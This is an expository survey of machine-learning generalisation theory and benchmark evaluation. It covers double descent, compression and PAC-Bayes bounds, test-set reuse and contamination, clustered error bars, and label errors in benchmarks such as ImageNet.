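With about 1,000 features, a perfect fit is only just possible and usually requires huge weights, which produce wild predictions on new inputs. Extra features give the learner more ways to fit the same labels, some with much smaller weights. In real problems the first few features carry useful information, so as features are added, the error on new inputs usually falls, rises towards the point where a perfect fit becomes possible, and then falls again. Belkin and co-authors called this pattern double descent in 2019, and Wilson traces it to work published in 1989.

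More data can therefore increase the error. With 1,100 features, the added error is 0.83 for 500 examples but 10.1 for 1,000, because the larger sample is closer to the point where a perfect fit is only just possible.

Belkin and co-authors found double descent in decision trees and ensembles as well as in neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues report an objection by Curth and co-authors, who measured the flexibility of several of these methods by an effective number of parameters. Plotted against that number, the curves had the traditional U shape, with one fall and one rise. The objection shows that the shape can depend on what the horizontal axis measures, although it does not cover deep networks.

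### Memorising rare cases

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that memorising labels may be necessary for good predictions when many kinds of input are rare. For example, if a collection of bird photographs contains only one picture of a species, a learner that treats its label as a probable mistake will do badly on later pictures of that species.

For example, suppose 10,000 rare kinds of input each have a probability of 1/20,000, and so make up half of the distribution. Each kind has one of two labels, which cannot be inferred from the other kinds. In a sample of 10,000, about 3,000 of the rare kinds occur exactly once, and their total probability is about 0.15. A learner that ignores these single examples has to guess the labels of new inputs of the same kinds, and gets half of them wrong. If all labels are correct, memorising the single examples lowers the learner's overall error rate by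 7.6 percentage points. If 10% of labels are flipped by mistake, memorising lowers the error rate on these kinds from 0.50 to 0.18, and the overall error rate by 4.9 points.

The sample doesn't show whether an odd example is mislabelled or belongs to a rare kind, so a learner must fit both to benefit from memorising the rare ones. Memorising a wrong label does harm when other examples already indicate the right one, as with an isolated error in the middle of a large group. Whether memorising helps overall depends on how many rare kinds there are and how noisy the labels are.

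### The case against uniform convergence

After the random-label experiments, many researchers looked for bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights rather than on the number of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks until they classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin.

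As the sample size n grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8 or more. The weights moved further from their starting values on larger samples, which raised the bounds more than the extra examples lowered them. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on the same problem, considered whether unusually large margins around the training examples might be the cause, but found no strong evidence that they were.

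Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself, which requires a sample to give an accurate estimate of the error of every function the learner might choose. As a contrived illustration, suppose that a trillion equally likely inputs form pairs of twins with the same label, and that a learner's function is wrong only on the twins of its training inputs. With 10,000 training examples, its population risk is about one in 100 million.

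For any sample T, training on the twins of T would give a function with the same tiny population risk that errs on every example in T. A uniform convergence bound must also cover that function, so the bound's margin must be close to 1, even though the function learned from T itself has almost no generalisation gap.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved a similar result for a linear classifier and two kinds of wide network, all trained by gradient descent on specially constructed data. In these cases, even if the class contains only functions that training produces and that have test error at most ε, any uniform convergence bound on the gap is at least 1 − ε.

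In the twin example, the problematic function has a much higher error on T than its population risk. An upper bound on population risk only has to rule out functions whose sample error is much lower than their population risk, so a one-sided bound would avoid the problem there. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, still become nearly vacuous in their examples. Their results do not cover training with explicit regularisation or show that every bound must fail on ordinary data.

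### Description length in place of class size

The union bound for a finite class gives every function an equal share of δ, the acceptable probability of failure. But the shares need not be equal. A function h can have the share δ × P(h), as long as the weights P(h) add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the population risk of h exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ × P(h) and solving for ε gives

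ε = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The weights can come from a code. Suppose a fixed code describes each function h in L(h) bits, and no description is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This bound replaces the logarithm of the class size with the description length of the chosen function, so the class can be infinite. If a class has 2²⁰ functions and each has a 20-bit description, L(h) × ln 2 equals ln|H|, and the bound reduces to the one-sided finite-class bound. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margins are as follows.

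| Description of the function | Bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 800 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 bytes | 80,000 | 0.74 |
| All weights of the small Inception network, 32 bits each | 53 million | 19 |

This bound is therefore useful only if the network can be compressed enormously. Unlike class size, however, description length distinguishes true labels from random ones. Writing out 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a function that fits them all almost always needs a description about as long. The bound's margin is then 1.07, which is too large to guarantee anything.

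PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a learner that draws a function at random from a distribution Q for each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the weights P, written KL(Q, P), replaces ln(1/P(h)), and the bound gains a small term that depends on n. If 1,024 functions with equal weights all do well and Q is uniform over them, KL(Q, P) is smaller than ln(1/P(h)) for any one of them by ln 1,024, or 10 bits. The guarantee covers the average risk of the 1,024 functions, not the risk of any one of them.

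### Simplicity as an explanation

Wilson argues that a soft preference for simple functions, together with these bounds, largely explains why models that can fit every label still generalise. For example, a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power fits simple data with a smooth curve that uses mainly the low powers, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also cites a compression bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, and evidence that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training.

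The preference for simple functions may come more from the network's design than from the training algorithm. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until they found networks with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. This may be because, among the weights that fit the data, those that give simple functions greatly outnumber the rest.

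Classical theory proves that a class of limited flexibility has a small generalisation gap. Newer explanations rely instead on properties of individual functions, such as small weights or short descriptions, and call these properties simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues are not convinced, because they think calling a preference for simple functions "Occam's razor" hides an assumption about the problem. Compression bounds are informative only when the problem is one where functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code.

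In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, smaller weights did not indicate a better function. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, a form of linear regression on transformed inputs, and obtained a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the error halved to 0.6%, but the size of the fitted weights rose from about 220 to 390.

Compression bounds remain valid despite this objection because they hold for any target. But they don't explain why training found a function that compresses well, or show whether it will find one on the next problem.

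Compression bounds also fail to explain why interpolating noisy labels can be harmless. Suppose that errors flip 10% of 50,000 binary labels. A function that fits them all needs at least about 23,000 bits to encode which labels are wrong. The bound on its risk is therefore about 0.40, and more data would not lower it. An 800-bit function that does not fit the flipped labels has an empirical risk of about 0.10 and a bound of about 0.175. A learner that minimised the bound would therefore stop short of interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that Wilson's bound resembles the classical trade-off between fit and complexity.

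### Bounds computed for language models

Several recent papers have computed bounds for language models in different settings. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bounds the loss of two pretrained models. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) covers classifiers, including some built from language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error from choosing a prompt for a fixed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) covers models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers.

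| Work | What the bound covers | Measured loss | Bound | Trivial level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 Small, original weights, smoothed predictions | 7.37 bits per token (stand-in) | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B, original weights, smoothed predictions | 6.43 bits per token (stand-in) | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Bazinet and colleagues | GPT-2 classifier of product reviews, unmodified | 0.010 (Huber loss) | 0.152 | 0.18 (maximum) |
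| Madras and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, unmodified, with a chosen prompt | 0.112 (error rate) | 0.468 | 0.5 |

The trivial level for GPT-2 Small is the loss from giving all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. At a loss of 14.84 bits, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 29,000, only 1.7 times what it would get from uniform guessing. The measured loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to about 1 in 165.

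Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtain the bound with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's internal state from a few of 24,576 learned features. Feeding the rebuilt state back into the model gives a stand-in with a similar loss. The bound is the sum of the stand-in's loss (7.37 bits), a term for its difference from the original model (0.22), a term for inputs that need an excluded feature (about 0.2), and a term for chance and the choice of allowed features (about 7.05).

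Most of that last term comes from a loose inequality. The stand-in may use 24,399 of the features, and the inequality bounds the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them by about 24,600. Choosing which features to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to leave out, and for that choice the inequality gives about 1,050. Using this figure would lower the bound from 14.84 to about 9.3 bits, so the difference from the trivial level depends heavily on how the bound is proved.

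Neither figure explains why GPT-2 avoided overfitting during pretraining. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fix the model before measuring it on 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens. For a fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a bound less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss. They acknowledge that this bound is tighter than theirs, but defend theirs as a link between generalisation and the model's internal structure. When they used less data to select the features, their GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 bits, more than the highest loss the smoothed model can have.

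The bound also limits the logarithmic loss only for smoothed predictions, not for the model's original ones. Smoothing leaves the weights unchanged but averages the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all tokens, which keeps the loss finite.

Bazinet and colleagues leave the target model unmodified and train a simpler surrogate whose error rate can be bounded. Whenever the target errs, either the surrogate errs too or the two disagree. The target's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. They can estimate the disagreement from extra unlabelled inputs. For an image network on CIFAR-10, a compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35.06%, compared with a test error of 5.84%. About 20 points came from the surrogate's bound and 15 from disagreement. A bound based on the size of the network's weights was about 4 × 10²¹%.

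Much of the surrogate's success comes from held-out data. It had already been trained on half of the training set, and the compressed part, about 30 bytes, added little or nothing to its accuracy. Bazinet and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 bound, 17.36%, by training a surrogate on a random subset and testing it on the rest. With labels for the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement, testing the target directly would have given a bound of about 6.4% at the same 99% confidence.

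Madras and colleagues treat a prompt as the description of a function and weight it by the probability a language model gives its text. For detecting hate speech, the prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?", with a training error of 0.131, a test error of 0.112 and a bound of 0.468 at 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (0.087) but a higher test error (0.141), and its bound of 1.63 was useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. This fits the argument for short descriptions, although it is one small dataset. The 0.468 bound covers only the choice of prompt, not Gemini's original training.

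Zhu and colleagues come closest to a useful guarantee for a model's training. They start from the language model Qwen3.5-4B and count only the description of the changes made during training. Ordinary fine-tuning makes too many changes, so its bounds are vacuous. They therefore train a teacher model in the ordinary way, then train a student to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy is 6–11% below its measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's accuracy.

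The guarantee applies only to the student, which keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In three of the four areas, the penalty for description length and sample size is 7–8%. By the formula, this corresponds to less than a kilobyte of changes for roughly 450,000 training questions. The bound also requires the base model to be independent of those questions, but many of them come from datasets that were public before Qwen3.5 appeared, so its pretraining may have included some.

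## Held-out tests: sampling error, reuse and overlap with training data

The most direct way to estimate a function's population risk is to measure its loss on labelled examples that were not used to build it, called a held-out set or test set. In the running example, the function that predicts 1 on e has an error rate of 0.125 on its training sample, but its error rate on new draws averages 0.20, which is its population risk.

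### Why the held-out estimate is unbiased

*Generalization* notes that once the function is fixed, estimating its error is just estimating a mean. If the population risk is R, the error rate on n examples has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). With R = 0.20 and 1,000 examples, this is 0.013, and about 95% of tests give an error rate between 0.175 and 0.225. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the hypothesis class or the training method, so it works even for a network that can fit random labels.

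A held-out test requires independent examples that come from the distribution on which people will use the function and that have not influenced the function. Schmidt (2025) explains the last condition in *Testing for Overfitting*. Training losses are not independent, because each training example helps to shape the function, but fixing the function before drawing the test examples makes the test losses independent. Tuning the learner's settings on the held-out scores removes this independence, and Schmidt sees little difference between such tuning and ordinary training.

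Practitioners therefore often split their data into a training set for fitting functions, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set to be used once at the end. *Generalization* says that the boundary between validation and test sets is often unclear, and that the accuracies in its own book come from validation sets.

The usual 95% interval can also be too narrow on small tests. It is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the measured score. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that with 100 questions the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

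### Choosing a winner by its test score

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 75% and take the same 500-question test. Each score is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1.9 points. But the highest of the 20 scores is biased upward, which statisticians call the winner's curse. It averages about 78.6% if the models' errors are independent, and about 77.6% if their scores have a correlation of 0.5 because some questions are hard for all of them.

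Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess because the whole benchmark has more tasks. The resulting corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

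On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place in February 2026 with 79.2%, and the correction was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Keeping the questions secret would not reduce this bias, because it comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

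This bias is modest when all the candidates exist before anyone sees a score. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the error rates of 1,000 such functions all to within 0.023, with 95% confidence. In practice, people see earlier scores before they build the next model, and those scores reveal information about the test labels.

For example, suppose the 10,000 labels are coin tosses. Someone submits 1,000 random lists of predictions, flips every prediction in the lists that score below 50%, and then submits the majority vote of all the lists. After the flips, the lists match only about 50.4% of the labels on average, but the majority vote matches about 60%, even though its accuracy on new examples is still 50%.

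More detailed feedback makes such attacks easier. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), if a leaderboard reports the best result so far under any weighting of several criteria, the test set size needed to withstand adaptive submissions can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

### The ImageNet replication and later evidence

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error could account for only about one point of the ImageNet drop, since the new test set had 10,000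 images.

The two remaining explanations were that researchers had adapted their models to the old test images, or that the new images came from a slightly different distribution. The later models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if adaptation were the main cause. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so an improvement from 70% to 80% on the old images corresponded to one from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new images. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

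Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. Online workers had selected the candidate images that belonged to each class, and the researchers built three test sets that differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who selected an image.

| Images chosen for the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
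| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets came from the same source, and the researchers removed wrongly labelled images by hand. So a detail of the cleaning process changed accuracy by about 14 points, far more than most improvements recorded on the benchmark.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the matching was biased. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy. Some images entered the new test set because their frequency was high by chance, another case of the winner's curse. After new measurements and a correction, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Adaptation could account for some of that remainder, because an equal drop for every model would leave the ranking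 and the gains intact.

Later evidence mostly agrees. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises a 2019 study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, which compared the public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data and found little overfitting. It also describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure overfitting by the length of the shortest description from which a referee who knows the field, but none of the test results, could reconstruct the model. The description-length bound then applies to the test set. If 100 bits are enough, the accuracy on 50,000 test examples overstates the true accuracy by at most about 0.027, with 95% confidence. The majority vote in the coin-toss example needs 1,000 bits, one per list to record whether it was reversed. For 10,000 examples, this gives a bound of 0.19, which is large enough to allow the vote's false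 gain of 0.10.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) compared choosing hyperparameters on the test data with choosing them on validation data. They used eight model designs on each of five datasets and tried 30 random settings per run. Across 36,000 trained models, tuning on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with fewer than 3,000 examples. The top model never changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but when only one model was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases.

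Old leaderboards therefore probably rank models more reliably than they estimate accuracy, if everyone tuned their models in the same way. The experiment used random search, which does not use earlier scores, so it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks like the majority vote.

### Test questions that occur in the training data

If a share w of the test questions also occur in the training data, the score splits into seen and unseen parts, just as population risk does:

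score = w × accuracy on seen questions + (1 − w) × accuracy on unseen questions.

If 20% of the test questions were in a model's training data, and the model answers all of those and 70% of the rest correctly, its test score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. A second model that had seen none of the questions and scored 74% would rank lower, although it is more accurate on new questions.

Some overlap is legitimate, because population risk includes repeated inputs. In the running example, 90% of new draws repeat an input from the sample. A score of 76% is correct if a fifth of the questions that people later ask will also be repeats, but it is misleading if the test overlaps with the training data more than real use does. Such overlap, called contamination, is a common worry about language models, because developers train them on text from the web, where many benchmarks are published.

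The measured overlap between test questions and training data depends heavily on what counts as the same question. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) looked for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces between 12 benchmarks and samples of four text collections. For nine of the benchmarks, under 0.3% of the questions matched in every sample.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead and found far more. They studied Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, and proceeded as follows:

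1. They took all of the model's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. A second model turned every text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar content.
3. For each test question, they picked up to 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of each training dataset.
4. A language model judged whether learning to solve the candidate would be enough to solve the test question. The researchers checked its judgments against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand.

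They found such "semantic duplicates" for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Together, the filters developers normally use removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

These percentages cannot be used as w together with the assumption that the model answers every seen item correctly, since Olmo 3 solved only 46% of the MBPP exercises. Many of the exercises are also routine, such as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain solutions to them.

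Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores using MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning puzzles. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, after replacing 500 of the examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 puzzles. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than models trained without the rewritten versions. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the uncontaminated model getting worse. Four versions of a puzzle in 10,000 examples matches the rate they estimated for a single MBPP exercise, but the rewritten puzzles together made up 5% of the training data, which is a large share for one benchmark.

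The result still suggests that deleting every overlapping question and averaging the rest may not be enough, because contamination can also raise accuracy on the remaining questions. That gain reflects a real improvement on puzzles of the same kind. In a related experiment, it did not extend to a different set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3's accuracy on those was close to chance throughout, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned nothing more general.

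### Related questions within a test

A test can also contain less information than its length suggests. Suppose a reading test asks ten questions about each of 100 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong at once. If scores on two questions in the same group have a correlation of ρ, and each group has m questions, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

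1 + ρ(m − 1).

*GYROval* (2026) gives this formula, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With ρ = 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. If each group of ten questions consisted of exact copies, ρ would be 1 and the test would give only as much precision as 100 independent questions.

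Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which do not require anyone to know ρ. Write sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score. Then

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group.

The product of two questions' deviations from the average score is positive when the model did better than average on both or worse than average on both. If scores within groups are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, accounting for the groups raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test, the standard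 error tripled.

The method needs many groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, are too narrow on small tests.

Clustered errors widen the interval around a score but leave the score unchanged. If related questions appear in both the training and test data, the score may be wrong as well. After a random 80–20 split of the 1,000 reading questions, a typical test question would share its passage with about seven training questions, so the test would measure accuracy on new questions about familiar passages. Splitting by group, with all of a passage's questions on the same side, measures accuracy on new passages. Hospitals that want to use a diagnostic program on new patients need to split by group, with all of a patient's scans on the same side.

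Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Averaging several tries removes some of this noise but adds no new questions. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and using six tries per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by 5/9. Unlimited tries would reduce it by only 2/3, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

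### What an average over single tries hides

Two models can have the same average accuracy and still differ greatly in how predictable they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a family four times.

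The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They got all 16 tries right in 86% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The table shows how a single-try error rate of 4% can lead to very different results.

| Where the errors fall | Right on all four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly and independently on every try | 85% | 52% |
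| Always on the same 4% of questions, at most one per family | 96% | 84% |
| Always on every question in 4% of the families | 96% | 96% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had a single-try accuracy of 95.6%. It was right on all four tries for 93.8% of questions and on all 16 tries for 80.5% of families. These results are closest to the middle row. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

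Failure on one question was only weakly related to failure on the others in its family. If failures on the four questions had been independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would have answered all four correctly in 77.4% of families, only slightly below the actual figure. A model that fails one version of a question can therefore usually answer the others, so trying only one version can easily give the wrong impression. The correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20 for the best 12 models, so the 544 questions give about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. Kelly and colleagues allowed for this correlation by resampling whole families to calculate error bars. They also kept families whole when they published a fifth of the questions, so no private question has a published variant.

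Models with similar average accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The single-try average is the right measure for someone who asks many unrelated questions once each, but a poor guide for an automated process in which one wrong step spoils the result.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so their test is harder than a random selection of easy questions and the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. They also have no comparable figure for people, because they did not give people the variants or ask them the same question twice. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

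## Test labels that are wrong or disputed

Wrong labels can make a test score misleading even if the test set is large, unpublished and separate from the training data. Adding more examples of the same quality reduces sampling error but not the error caused by wrong labels.

### When label errors are unrelated to the model's errors

Suppose every question has two possible answers, a model has a true accuracy of A, and a share L of the labels are wrong, independently of whether the model is right. The model earns a mark when it and the label are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with two possible answers they must then coincide. Therefore

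measured accuracy = A(1 − L) + (1 − A)L.

If a model's true accuracy is 95% and 5% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. A perfect model scores 95%, because each wrong label counts as an error.

The formula equals L + (1 − 2L)A, so with 5% wrong labels, each extra point of true accuracy raises the score by 0.9 points. Models keep their order on average, but the differences between them look slightly smaller. Anyone who knows L can recover the true accuracy by subtracting L from the score and dividing by 1 − 2L, but the result depends heavily on L. A score of 90.5% implies a true accuracy of 95% if 5% of the labels are wrong, and 97.1% if 7% are.

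In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand showed that unexpected label errors shrink the apparent odds of a class towards 1. If an input has label 1 with probability 0.95 and 5% of labels are flipped, the probability appears to be 0.905, so odds of 19 to 1 look like 9.5 to 1. The more common label stays the same, but decisions that depend on a higher probability threshold can change. If a doctor treats patients only when their probability of disease is above 0.90, the same error rate would make a patient with a true probability of 0.92 appear to be at 0.878 and go untreated.

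A well-calibrated model can also look overconfident. If it is right on 95% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.95, only 90.5% of them will match the labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that enlarging the test, averaging the labels or taking a majority vote does not in general remove this bias. A majority vote can reduce it, however. If three people each independently mislabel 5% of the examples, their majority is wrong on about 0.7%.

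### When the model makes the same mistakes as the labels

Independence is often a poor assumption. Write M for the model's error rate and B for the share of questions on which the model and the label are both wrong. With two possible answers,

measured accuracy = 1 − M − L + 2B.

The table keeps the model's error rate and the label error rate at 5% each and changes only how far the errors overlap.

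| Overlap between the errors | B | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| As expected by chance | 0.0025 | 90.5% |
| Half of the model's errors match wrong labels | 0.025 | 95% |
| All of the model's errors match wrong labels | 0.05 | 100% |

A perfect model would score 95% on a test where 5% of the labels are wrong. A model that gets 5% of the questions wrong can match or beat that score by reproducing the label errors, so choosing models by score would favour those that copy the errors.

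Such copying limits how much a very high score can mean. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, estimates that about 97.1% of its labels are correct. It warns that a model scoring much above this figure would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. The estimate comes from one listener's check of 197 clips, and three of that listener's own labels turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 86.13%, so the limit does not yet matter for this dataset.

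A model's errors are likely to overlap with errors in the test labels when one process produces both the training and the test labels, because the model can learn that process's mistakes. They can also overlap when people check labels that a machine has suggested. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed class with annotators who did not. Those who saw it favoured it in Pascal VOC and part of COCO, two standard image collections, but hardly or not at all in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. A model similar to the one that made the suggestions could therefore score too high on Pascal VOC and that part of COCO.

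A second labeller helps identify doubtful test labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an independent labeller disagreed with the test labels on 37 items, about 3.5% of the test set. The classifier under test was wrong on 39.9% of those items and on 12.2% of the rest. Accepting either label would raise its accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%, because most of its errors were on items where the labellers agreed.

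### Hard image benchmarks

People often build harder benchmarks by keeping only the examples that current models get wrong. A model that correctly identifies a mislabelled image also counts as wrong, so this method collects label errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people had already relabelled in two separate projects. By Guo's preferred relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, rising to 61% among the images where all of 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label. All 66 disagreed with the label on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

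ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet. Guo matched these to their relabelled originals and found that, for 32% of those with a clear relabelling, none of the accepted answers was correct. Guo then rescored 103 models in two ways. The results for the best model are below.

| Accepted answers | Images | Score before | Score after |
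|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: the benchmark's answers plus any class the relabellers found | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict: only classes the relabellers found | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

Lenient scoring can never lower a score, since it only adds accepted answers. Strict scoring leaves out images that contain no ImageNet class and gives no credit for naming an absent one. Under strict scoring, the model gained credit on 26% of its supposed errors, worth about nine points, but lost credit on 13% of its supposed successes, worth about eight. In those successes, the model's answer matched the label, but the class they named was not in the image. The net gain of one point is not clearly different from zero. The jump to 70.5% therefore counts the right answers that were marked wrong under the old labels, without subtracting the wrong answers that were marked right.

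The rankings changed much less than the scores. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was 0.90 on a sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, so about 5% of pairs swapped. Two AI models supplied the corrections for that sample, and they miss many wrong labels. With strict human corrections on the ImageNet half, tau was 0.93 and the top ten models moved by at most two places.

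The corrected labels are uncertain too, since the two relabelling projects agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right. Some images are also hard to classify even when their labels are right. Guo took images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had got wrong and kept the 444 that both projects confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Other models' accuracy rose from 22% on the unfiltered set to 44% on the confirmed images, which is still low.

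### Finding wrong labels from the models' answers

Relabelling a whole benchmark is expensive, but the answers of many models can show which labels to check first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a method that psychologists developed for exams. Item response theory gives each model an ability and each question a curve:

Pr(model matches the answer key) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

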